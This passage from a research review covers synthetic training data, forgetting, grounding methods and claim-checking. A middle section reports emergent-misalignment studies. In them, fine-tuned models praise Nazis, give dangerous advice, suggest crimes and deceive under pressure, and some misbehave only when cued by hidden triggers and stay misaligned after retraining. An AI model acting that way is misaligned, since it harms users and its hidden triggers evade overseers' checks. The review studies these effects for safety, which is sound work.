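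The second remedy is to train only some of the student's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They froze everything else, including the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the student's factual knowledge. This prevents the student from learning any new facts, which is fine if the data are only meant to teach it how to respond.

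| Method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the unknown facts | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Best method that restricts changes to the parameters | 94.8% | 83.4% |

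Self-distillation limited the drop from the peak to about two points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. LoRA (last row), which trains a small set of added parameters, helped much less, as did several similar methods, so keeping the parameters close to where they started isn't enough. The researchers also tried applying the second term only to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy rated most probable at each position. This protected old facts as well as the full version did, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection seems to come from preserving the ranking among plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

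Self-distillation worked about as well on the two larger models. Training all the attention layers worked less well, because those models could still learn enough new facts that way to forget old ones. The researchers had to restrict training to one of the four sets of parameters in each attention layer. A developer would therefore need to retest this remedy on each new student. Nobody has shown how either remedy performs on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

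Dang and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of putting some known facts at the end of training. They started with the worst case, data made up entirely of unknown facts. When known facts made up the last 20% of training, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped much less.

### A test on model-written instructions

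Developers rarely fine-tune an assistant on thousands of bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and responses. Another model picked out examples that contained factual knowledge and turned them into short questions. The researchers then used SLiCK to identify 229 held-out questions that Qwen had known securely. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, which is based on how often a judge prefers the model's responses to reference answers.

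| Method | Drop from the peak (86.9%) | Change from the start | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

The order matches the earlier experiments, but the three drops are only 17, four and two questions out of 229. Ordinary fine-tuning lost only six questions compared with its own starting point. The AlpacaEval scores are based on 200 instructions and vary by one or two points between runs, so the difference between the first two methods could be chance.

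Ordinary fine-tuning also produced the peak of 86.9%, at the end of its third epoch. A developer who stopped there would have had a more accurate model than either remedy produced after five epochs, although the remedies don't depend on stopping at the right moment. The test didn't separate true statements in Alpaca from false ones. Earlier audits found errors in many model-written responses of this kind, so some of the lost accuracy may come from mistakes in the data rather than from facts that were new to the student.

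## Can factual errors change how a model behaves on unrelated matters?

A model fine-tuned on wrong answers in one narrow field sometimes starts giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although its fine-tuning data contained only code.

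The finding raises a worry about hallucinations in training data, since they are also wrong answers. The evidence for emergent misalignment is strong when deliberately wrong answers fill much of the dataset, but much weaker for accidental errors at ordinary rates.

### Wrong advice in eight fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct answer to each question, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail, and their errors were harder to spot.

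The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, while training on wrong answers caused a good deal of it in every field. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

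Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it too became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A judge that consistently preferred false answers could therefore do the same kind of harm as false answers in a fine-tuning set.

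To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious and sarcastic ones who give bad advice. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

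### How much of the data has to be wrong?

The same team mixed correct and wrong answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, 75% of the answers had to be insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% wrong data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, the researchers tested training data that was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct, in coding, finance, health and law. They measured performance within each field, and used the standard questions for emergent misalignment to measure what they call moral alignment. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that reliably good performance requires at least 50% correct data. Moral alignment was less sensitive to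 errors. It fell noticeably only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and wrong code didn't affect it at all.

The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of wrong data, which matter most for ordinary datasets. The results section calls the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant. According to the abstract, that much wrong data badly damages performance in the field but does not affect moral alignment. According to the discussion and conclusion, both get dramatically worse. The claim mentioned earlier, that even 10% wrong data makes a model more harmful, comes from those later sections, so it deserves little weight.

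Low misalignment scores on the standard questions may also hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a version with 20% fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall. They then asked the same questions with a reference to the sea.

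| Usual question | Misaligned | Version about the sea | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip | 0% | The same, on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party of historical figures | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |

The effect was larger with insecure code. When the training data was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt also included an instruction to format the answer as Python text. With that instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code, and some misalignment remained when only 5% was.

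Good data may therefore teach a student in which contexts to behave badly, rather than stop the bad behaviour. This also makes further training on good data, a common remedy, look less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data.

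### Some wrong answers matter more than others

Even within a set of uniformly bad advice, the examples differ a great deal in how much misalignment they cause. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated each example's contribution with influence functions, which approximate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

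$$\frac{d\varphi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\varphi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m$$

Here φ measures the behaviour of interest (misaligned answers), w_m is the weight of example m in training, and ℓ_m is the model's loss on that example. ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model. An example has a high influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. H is far too large to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it.

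Researchers tested the influence estimates by removing examples and training again, 12 times for each condition. OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

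The examples with the most influence tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but these traits explained only part of the ranking, which also depended on the model. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but for career and educational advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. A developer therefore can't compile one list of dangerous examples and reuse it for every student model. The method also needs a model that is already misaligned, so it can't screen a dataset before the first training run.

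Training the student on a random 5% of the bad advice, or about 295 examples, with no other data mixed in, caused as much misalignment as training it on the whole set. When Wang and colleagues mixed 300 wrong health answers with 5,700 correct ones, they measured no misalignment. The two experiments used different models and fields, but the contrast suggests that the share of wrong answers matters as well as their number.

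### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

The usual response to bad training examples is to delete them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting them with having another model write a better answer to the same question. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples. He then deleted or corrected a randomly chosen 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad answers and repeated the training, using the same number of steps each time and running each version three times.

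A small Gemini model wrote the corrections. Given the question and the bad answer, it had to write accurate, safe advice for the same situation, in the same format and tone and within 25% of the original length. It also had to give real advice instead of just telling the person to see a doctor. A judge model rated how bad the advice was on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 1,712 answers in the 25% version, the average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7, but 14 of the corrections (0.8%) still scored above 50.

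The last column of the table below shows what share of the coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions were misaligned. The middle column is calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Change to the bad answers | Bad answers as a share of all data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| 10% deleted | 47% | 28.4% |
| 10% corrected | 45% | 24.8% |
| 25% deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| 25% corrected | 38% | 19.5% |
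| 50% deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| 50% corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting bad answers worked better than deleting them at every level, although the difference at 10% could be chance. Deletion shrinks the dataset, so it leaves a larger share of bad answers than correction does, but this doesn't explain the whole advantage. Correcting 25% of the bad answers left a higher share of them in the data than deleting 50% did (38% against 33%), yet the model gave fewer misaligned answers.

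Correction also improved the models' medical advice. On 200 medical questions that Epifano had kept out of training, answers scored 12.9 points higher when a quarter of the bad advice was corrected than when it was deleted. Multiple-choice medical tests did not show this improvement, as every model scored within a point of the original, even though the judged quality of the models' written answers varied by more than 50 points.

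Epifano ran several more versions to find out why the corrections worked. In one, he had a model reword 10% of the bad answers and told it to keep every claim, including the false ones. Misalignment was 29.6%, close to the 28.5% for the untouched data, so new wording alone didn't seem to help. The judge rated the reworded answers about as bad as the originals, at 82.9 against 81.6. But when he read some of them, he found that the meaning had changed. In one, "often considered harmless" had become "completely safe". A developer who relies on a judge's average would miss this kind of error, because the average can stay almost the same while individual claims change.

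In other versions, he deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added 1,712 good answers to different questions.

| Good answers added | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| Model's answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
| Model's answers to questions about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets | 21.8% |
| Human answers to the same non-medical questions | 26.3% |

Good answers on other subjects clearly help, and telling the model to be especially careful and honest when writing them made no measurable difference. Epifano concludes that the benefit comes from correct data. The results in the last row don't fit that conclusion well. Those answers came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and had been accepted by the people who asked the questions, so most were presumably correct, yet they had almost no effect. Something about how a model writes a helpful answer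 may matter as well as its accuracy.

Training the already misaligned models on corrected answers also worked, cutting the rate from 28.5% to 2.4% in 107 steps. Training on correct answers to other medical questions cut it to 2.5%, while ordinary chat data left it at 14.9%. Epifano notes that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently rapid recoveries largely vanish when the compared answers are matched for length, so such repairs need careful controls. He matched the length of his training answers approximately. He did not test the models on questions that resembled the bad medical data, so they may still have the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

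Correcting bad data also worked better than deleting it in two other settings, one with a Gemma model and one with risky financial advice. All the experiments trained very few parameters, and at least a quarter of the data was bad even in the cleanest version, so they don't show whether correcting a few scattered mistakes in a mostly accurate dataset would change a student's behaviour.

### Do accidental errors have the same effect?

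The wrong answers in these studies differ from ordinary hallucinations in two ways that probably matter. Most of the datasets contain far more errors than audits of model-written data usually find, and their errors all push the model in the same direction. When every health answer is bad, the model can fit all of them by acting as a character who gives bad advice. If a tenth of the answers are wrong by accident, that character fits the other nine-tenths badly, so training should do little to strengthen it.

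A student could still learn to misbehave only in certain contexts if the errors had something in common, as the fish recipes did. Accidental errors may also have something in common, because generators make more mistakes on obscure subjects. But a wrong date for an obscure battle looks less like the work of a malicious adviser than a poisoned recipe does.

Harmless factual errors can also cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. To produce these answers, they asked the model for wrong ones, then asked it three times to make each one more wrong, and sorted the results into five levels. A trivia answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

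Misalignment rose with the level, from 4% to over 60% in mathematics. The less likely the model had rated the answers to be true before training, the more misaligned it became. After training, it answered open questions wrongly but still rated the true answer as more probable in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes the misalignment, because the model is in effect learning to state things it represents as false.

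One experiment tested the idea on single facts, using two false versions of each of 12 recent news events. For one version, the generator was instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, the instructions described a world in which the outcome had really happened. The training data included the questions and answers but not these instructions. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the models trained on it came to represent the false outcome as true. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, so checking for harmful content would not have exposed either version.

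If this explanation is right, most hallucinations should do little to a student's character, because they are usually plausible and a student with no knowledge to the contrary can believe them. They would still make its answers less accurate, since students absorb plausible falsehoods best. The risk to behaviour would be greater if the student knew more than its generator, as when a new model is trained on an older one's answers, because it would learn to repeat many claims that it could recognise as false.

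Nobody has tested this prediction on accidental errors. All the false data in *Knowingly Wrong* and the OpenAI study was deliberate. In the OpenAI study, subtle errors did at least as much harm as obvious ones. This can be reconciled with the result in *Knowingly Wrong*, because GPT-4o wrote its subtly wrong answers on request and could presumably tell that many of them were wrong.

### Evidence at realistic rates

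The closest test of accidental errors is in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, written by people who weren't trying to mislead anyone. They also used other human datasets, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software. After they excluded incoherent models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Since the maths set contained only poor answers, a high density of errors doesn't seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

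However, the test has a serious weakness. Training on human text made GPT-4o incoherent within five to ten steps, whether the answers were good or bad. Excluding the incoherent models may have left mainly models that had seen few of the errors. The researchers don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data. Hallucinated text from a model similar to the one being trained would be less likely to cause incoherence, so it would allow longer training and a better test.

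Other evidence suggests that small amounts of bad data can make a model less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions. They measured honesty by comparing what a model says when asked plainly with what it says under pressure to lie, for example when selling a product with harmful ingredients. Adding 1% bad advice lowered a Qwen model's honesty score by 25% compared with the original, and a Llama model's by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty at 1% to 5% bad data, with only marginal improvement from lowering the share.

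These proportions are realistic, but the errors were still deliberate and harmful. A second test by Hu and colleagues also gave erratic results for Llama. Its deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The drop at 5% suggests that much of the variation is noise, since a little bad data is unlikely to make the model more honest.

Small effects are also hard to attribute to false data. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. A judge classed 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on odd tastes in art, and 4.52% after training on crude toilet humour. Those rates are comparable to the 4.01% another team reported for deliberately bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the form of the prompts,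 but not their content, could also change the strength of the effect considerably.

The choice of student model also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found very large differences in susceptibility. The two newest were the least susceptible, although newer models weren't consistently safer across the whole group.

To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of the student model on an ordinary model-written dataset and another on the same dataset after people had corrected its accidental errors. They would then ask both models the usual questions, along with others on the subjects where the errors had been. If harmless data alone produces a misalignment rate of 5%, detecting a rise to 6% with reasonable confidence would require about 8,000 answers from each model, and several training runs to account for variation between runs. Epifano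 collected 1,120 answers per run, which was enough to detect an effect of nine percentage points but probably not an effect of one.

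## How can the generator be kept to its sources?

A developer can prevent many unsupported additions by grounding the generator, which means giving it a source text and telling it to use nothing else. ReAlign does this with web search, and DoG-Instruct does it with human documents. But the invented press release about Shazam had a source too, so the developer also has to restrict what the generator writes and check that it complied.

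### Restricting and checking each answer

Suppose the source is again the sentence that gives the Commodore 64's release year and memory. A grounded procedure could work like this:

1. The generator receives the sentence together with a question, such as what the computer cost.
2. The instructions allow only claims that the source contains, and tell the generator to reply "not stated" if the answer isn't there.
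3. The generator replies "not stated". The developer can then drop the question, look for a better source, or keep the example to teach the student abstention.
4. If the generator does make claims, a program lists the names, numbers and negations in its answer and looks for each of them in the source.

The second step gives the generator an alternative to inventing a price. The fourth would have caught all four unsupported additions in the earlier rewrite, since "August", "$595", "8-bit" and "Intel" are names or numbers that the source lacks. It would also raise some false alarms, such as when a source has "a dozen" and the answer has "12".

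This kind of check misses changes in meaning that don't affect names, numbers or negations, such as the change from "would duplicate" to "will duplicate" in the light-rail rewrite.

A stricter option is to let the model edit the source but not write freely. ProX, for example, has a small model write editing programs that delete or tidy parts of a web page. A model that can only delete text can't invent a price, but it can still change the meaning, for example by cutting "only" from "only about 200 new riders". Such a model also can't turn a page into an answer to a question, which most alignment data requires.

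### RePro: a reward for staying close to the source

Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained a generator to rewrite web pages faithfully for use in pre-training. Their prompt forbids claims that the original doesn't contain, but they also used reinforcement learning to reward faithful rewrites. The generator, a model with 1 or 4 billion parameters, writes eight versions of each page, and training makes the versions that score above the group's average more probable. The score for a rewrite x′ of a page x is

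$$r = 3\,[Q(x') - Q(x)] + \mathbb{I}[B(x,x') \ge 0.65] + \mathbb{I}[\text{same structure}] + \mathbb{I}[\,|x'| \le 1.25\,|x|\,]$$

Q is a quality score of up to 5 from DataMan, a small language model. The other three terms each add a point if the rewrite passes a test of faithfulness. The first test uses BERTScore, B, to check that the rewrite is similar in meaning to the original. In the second, another model checks that lists and plain paragraphs keep their format. The third limits the rewrite to 125% of the original length.

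Rewarding quality alone favours invention because DataMan scores each text without the source. Its criteria include knowledge novelty, professionalism and originality, and a page with an exact price and a chip maker may well look more informative than one without. Accuracy is also a criterion, but that score can only reflect whether a claim looks right. When Yu and Xiong removed the three faithfulness terms, the quality score rose quickly to a high level and the other three measures fell sharply. Removing only the length term produced much longer texts. They didn't try rewarding faithfulness without quality, because the generator would simply learn to copy the page.

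The weights still leave room for unfaithful rewrites. A rewrite earns three points if it passes all three tests without improving the quality score, or if it fails all three but raises the quality score by one. In practice the generator learned to improve faithfulness and quality together, probably because tidying a messy web page rarely requires adding facts.

In the best-known result, RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points in the originals, measured on 30,000 pages. They omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites by larger models that had only been prompted. However, this measures recall, so it counts what the rewrite lost or contradicted but not what it added. RePro's reward limits additions only indirectly, through length and overall similarity, and one false date in a long page would hardly affect either.

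The paper's printed examples contain small changes of this kind. On one page, a reply to an interview question begins "i THINK", and the rewrite states the answer as fact. The answer happens to be right, so dropping the hedge did no harm there. Another page describes the model Kate Upton as representing *Elle* for September 2013. The rewrite calls her "renowned" and puts her on the cover, neither of which is in the original.

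Grounding can also exclude useful knowledge, because a strong generator's additions are often true. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote questions and answers about web pages with no reward for faithfulness. The student trained on them scored 23.0 on tests of world knowledge, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the student trained on RePro's rewrites scored 21.2. Across all 22 tests, RePro's student scored higher, at 21.7 versus 20.8. Yu and Xiong attribute much of the other method's gain to knowledge that came from the generator rather than from the pages.

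### SynPro: a judge for questions and answers

The follow-up method, SynPro, comes closer to alignment data. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, train one generator to rephrase documents and another to reformat them, mostly as questions with answers. Both start from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. The reward is

$$r = Q(\tilde{x}) + F(x,\tilde{x}) + 3\,I(\tilde{x})$$

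where x is the source and x̃ is the new text. Q is again the DataMan score, and F is 1 for a faithful text and 0 for an unfaithful one. I estimates how useful the text would be to the student at its current stage of training, which steers the generator towards material that the student hasn't yet absorbed.

For rephrasing, F combines RePro's three tests, and a text that fails any of them scores zero. Those tests don't suit reformatting, since a set of questions and answers should look different from the original page. Yu and Xiong therefore had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 10,000 examples and trained a smaller Qwen model to reproduce the labels. Given the source and the reformatted text, the Qwen model classifies each question-answer pair as faithful, having an off-topic question, or having a wrong or unsupported answer. It reached 95% accuracy on validation examples.

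They tested the generators on 1,000 documents that they had not used to train them.

| Generator | Rephrasing: average BERTScore | Reformatting: share the judge marked faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Trained with all rewards | 0.75 | 96.1% |

The middle row shows that a reward for quality doesn't always lead to invention. Without the faithfulness reward, the rephrased texts became less faithful to their sources than before training, but the reformatted texts became more faithful. Learning to write coherent answers probably helped by itself, because 57.0% of the untrained model's reformatted outputs were in the "wrong or unsupported answer" group. A larger model would presumably have started well above 34.8%. The prompt may also have contributed to the low starting point, because it calls for up to eight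 varied questions with correct answers but has no rule against outside facts and no option to reply "not stated".

The 96.1% figure needs caution because the same judge supplied the reward. Reinforcement learning can find outputs that a judge wrongly accepts, and a judge that is wrong about 5% of the time can't measure a rate this high very precisely. As a separate check, Yu and Xiong used another model to extract the names from the reformatted texts and compared them with the sources. The match exceeded 80% for 76% of the trained generator's texts, compared with 62% of the untrained generator's. This supports a real improvement, but the gap is much smaller than the judge found. The two checks measure different things, since an answer can use the right names and still be wrong.

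One of the printed examples contains this error. According to the source, many people treasured the militia system because it tended to deprive the government of an excuse to keep a standing army. An early version of the generator, already trained for faithfulness, wrote a question about which system people had *criticised* for this, with the militia system as the answer. Yu and Xiong describe all the outputs in this example as grounded in the source. A program that compared names, numbers and negations would also have accepted the question.

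Training on faithful data also produced better student models. The researchers measured the gap in test accuracy between a student trained repeatedly on the same small set of human texts and one trained on plenty of fresh human text, then measured how much of that gap each kind of synthetic data closed.

| Generator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained with all rewards | 79% |
| Without the usefulness reward | 52% |
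| Without the faithfulness reward | 39% |
| Prompted only, with no training | 39% |
| Without the quality reward | 26% |

These results are for a student with 400 million parameters. Removing the quality reward did even more damage than removing the faithfulness reward, so the two seem complementary. In a larger student, SynPro's lead over repeated reading fell only from 4.1 points to 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning. The tests measure general ability and knowledge, though, so they don't show whether students trained on faithful text hallucinate less.

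### What carries over to alignment data

The general method should carry over to alignment data, because a developer who rewrites assistant responses has a source for each one and can reward the generator for staying close to it. The reward is also likely to push the generator towards inventing details if it comes from a judge that prefers detailed, confident answers and doesn't see the source. Training the generator needn't take much compute. RePro's smaller generator took 29 hours on one H100 chip to train, and then 698 hours to rewrite 72 billion tokens.

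The specific tests need changing for alignment data. RePro's length limit would reject many of ReAlign's worked solutions, which were much longer than the originals. Overall similarity is also the wrong measure, because a good answer to one question may cover only a fraction of a long source. SynPro's judge suits alignment data better because it checks each question and answer against the source.

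SynPro's usefulness reward may be risky in fine-tuning. It favours content that the student model hasn't learned, and training on true but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate.

Rephrasing is already common at large laboratories, at least for pre-training. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several European universities, lists MiniMax-M1, Trinity Large, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and Nemotron 3 among recent releases that rely on some form of it. Their use of rephrasing doesn't show how carefully the developers compare the rephrased texts with the originals.

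### SYNTH: questions written from the answers

The same paper presents SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It is meant to replace pre-training and all later stages, so it includes the question-and-answer examples and refusals that developers normally add during alignment training.

Like Nguyen and colleagues' method, SYNTH uses back-translation. One model reads a Wikipedia passage and writes a question about it. A second model receives the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes reasoning and then an answer. The researchers had trained both models on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They repeated the process about 100 times per passage, varying the type of question, its difficulty and the imagined user.

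A fifth of the questions require a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the student doesn't learn to answer everything. Symbols in the reasoning also mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

To test factual precision, the researchers asked models about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into atomic claims and labelled each as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. The precision column below leaves out the inconclusive claims, while the last column counts them against the model.

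| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 600 million parameters | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct, 3.8 billion parameters | About 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, mixture of experts | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | About 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
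| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | About 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The last three models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to the paper, the SYNTH models have the highest precision in every size group, but in this group the SYNTH model is about a point behind both of the others, well within the margin of error. It clearly leads in the last column, and it was trained on far less text.

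The test also favours SYNTH, because its models had trained many times on passages about exactly these subjects. The researchers therefore tried 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. On these, the SYNTH mixture of experts declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%, and its precision on the answers it attempted fell to 62%. OLMoE declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. Each answer that the SYNTH model attempted contained about five supported claims and three contradicted ones, compared with 19 and four for OLMoE. Training on grounded data therefore taught the model its sources well and made it decline more often on subjects outside them, but it didn't make the answers it still attempted on those subjects accurate.

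The uncertainty symbols were also partly informative. In the mixture-of-experts model, 41% of claims were supported when uncertain symbols dominated the reasoning, and 50% when confident symbols did. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, the share was 17% either way. Removing the reasoning from the training data lowered a 600-million-parameter model's TruthfulQA score from 42.6% to 33.5% but hardly changed its recall of facts. That comparison used one run of each version.

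A fairer test of the data kept the architecture and the number of training steps the same. A model trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned on conversations and exam questions, averaged 10.2% on eight sets of open questions, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH model. This is good evidence that turning articles into questions and answers helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grounding. That would require comparing SYNTH with a second version whose answers were written from memory.

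*It's All Training* criticises two earlier methods for being less strictly grounded. It says that EntiGraph, which writes about relations between the things named in a document, can introduce claims that aren't in the document. It also says that Active Reading, in which a model devises its own ways of studying a text, has no explicit step for verifying facts. Both objections are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either method. A similar objection applies to SYNTH. Its pipeline, as described, gives the answering model a passage but doesn't check the finished answer against it. The paper calls the resulting claims verified, but supplying a passage doesn't verify what a model writes about it.

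### Where grounding stops helping

A grounded generator repeats whatever is in its source, including the September release date on the hobbyist's Commodore 64 page. Sources also go out of date. SYNTH's makers added 130 documents to cover recent events, AI research published after their Wikipedia snapshot, and facts about the models. The documents about the models could also help keep a student model from naming another company as its developer.

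Sometimes the source is accurate but is about the wrong subject. A search for the Commodore 64's price could return a page about the Commodore 128. A faithful answer would then give the wrong computer's price, and checking it against the page would not reveal the mistake. Back-translation largely avoids this problem because the question is written to fit an existing passage. A developer who starts from real users' questions has to search for passages, and needs to check that each one is about the right subject before checking the answer against it.

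Omitted conditions are harder to catch. Suppose a leaflet says that adults may take a tablet twice a day unless they have kidney disease. The answer "Adults may take it twice a day" adds nothing to the leaflet, so a judge that checks for support could easily accept it, but it is dangerous advice for readers with kidney disease. RePro's measure of key points would count the omission only if the judge had listed the exception as a key point. A developer could add words such as "unless", "only" and "except" to the list that the program compares, and flag any that appear in the source but not in the answer. That would produce many false alarms, since a short answer rightly leaves out most of a long source.

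Many alignment examples have no source. No passage settles whether someone should lend money to a brother who hasn't repaid the last loan, and a judge like SynPro's would mark most sensible advice as unsupported. Even in SYNTH, the creative writing tasks don't start from a passage. A developer can still ground the factual parts of an answer about the loan, such as the law on unpaid loans between relatives. The advice itself needs a different standard, for example a written set of principles.

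## How can false claims be found before training?

Grounding reduces unsupported additions but doesn't eliminate them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a given document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. Much alignment data also comes from models that had no source. In either case, a developer can search the finished data for false claims before training.

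### Checking claims against evidence

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Select the responses that make factual claims. A poem or an apology can skip the check.
2. Split each response into atomic claims that make sense alone. "It had 64 KB of memory" becomes "The Commodore 64 had 64 KB of memory".
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim, either from the generator's source or by searching.
4. Ask a verifier whether the evidence supports the claim.
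5. Delete the claims that fail, correct them, or replace the answer with an abstention.

Suppose a response contains the claim that Intel made the Commodore 64's processor, and a search finds a page listing MOS Technology as the maker. Correcting the name keeps the answer useful. Deleting the claim takes no further research, but someone has to repair the surrounding text. The pipeline in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), for example, removes incorrect claims and merges the rest into a new document. Replacing the claim with an abstention is appropriate when the student model can't answer the question either, but if the student can name the maker, an abstention trains it to withhold a correct answer.

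Each check in the fourth step has to take little compute because the step runs many times per document. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 atomic claims each. Comparing every claim with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

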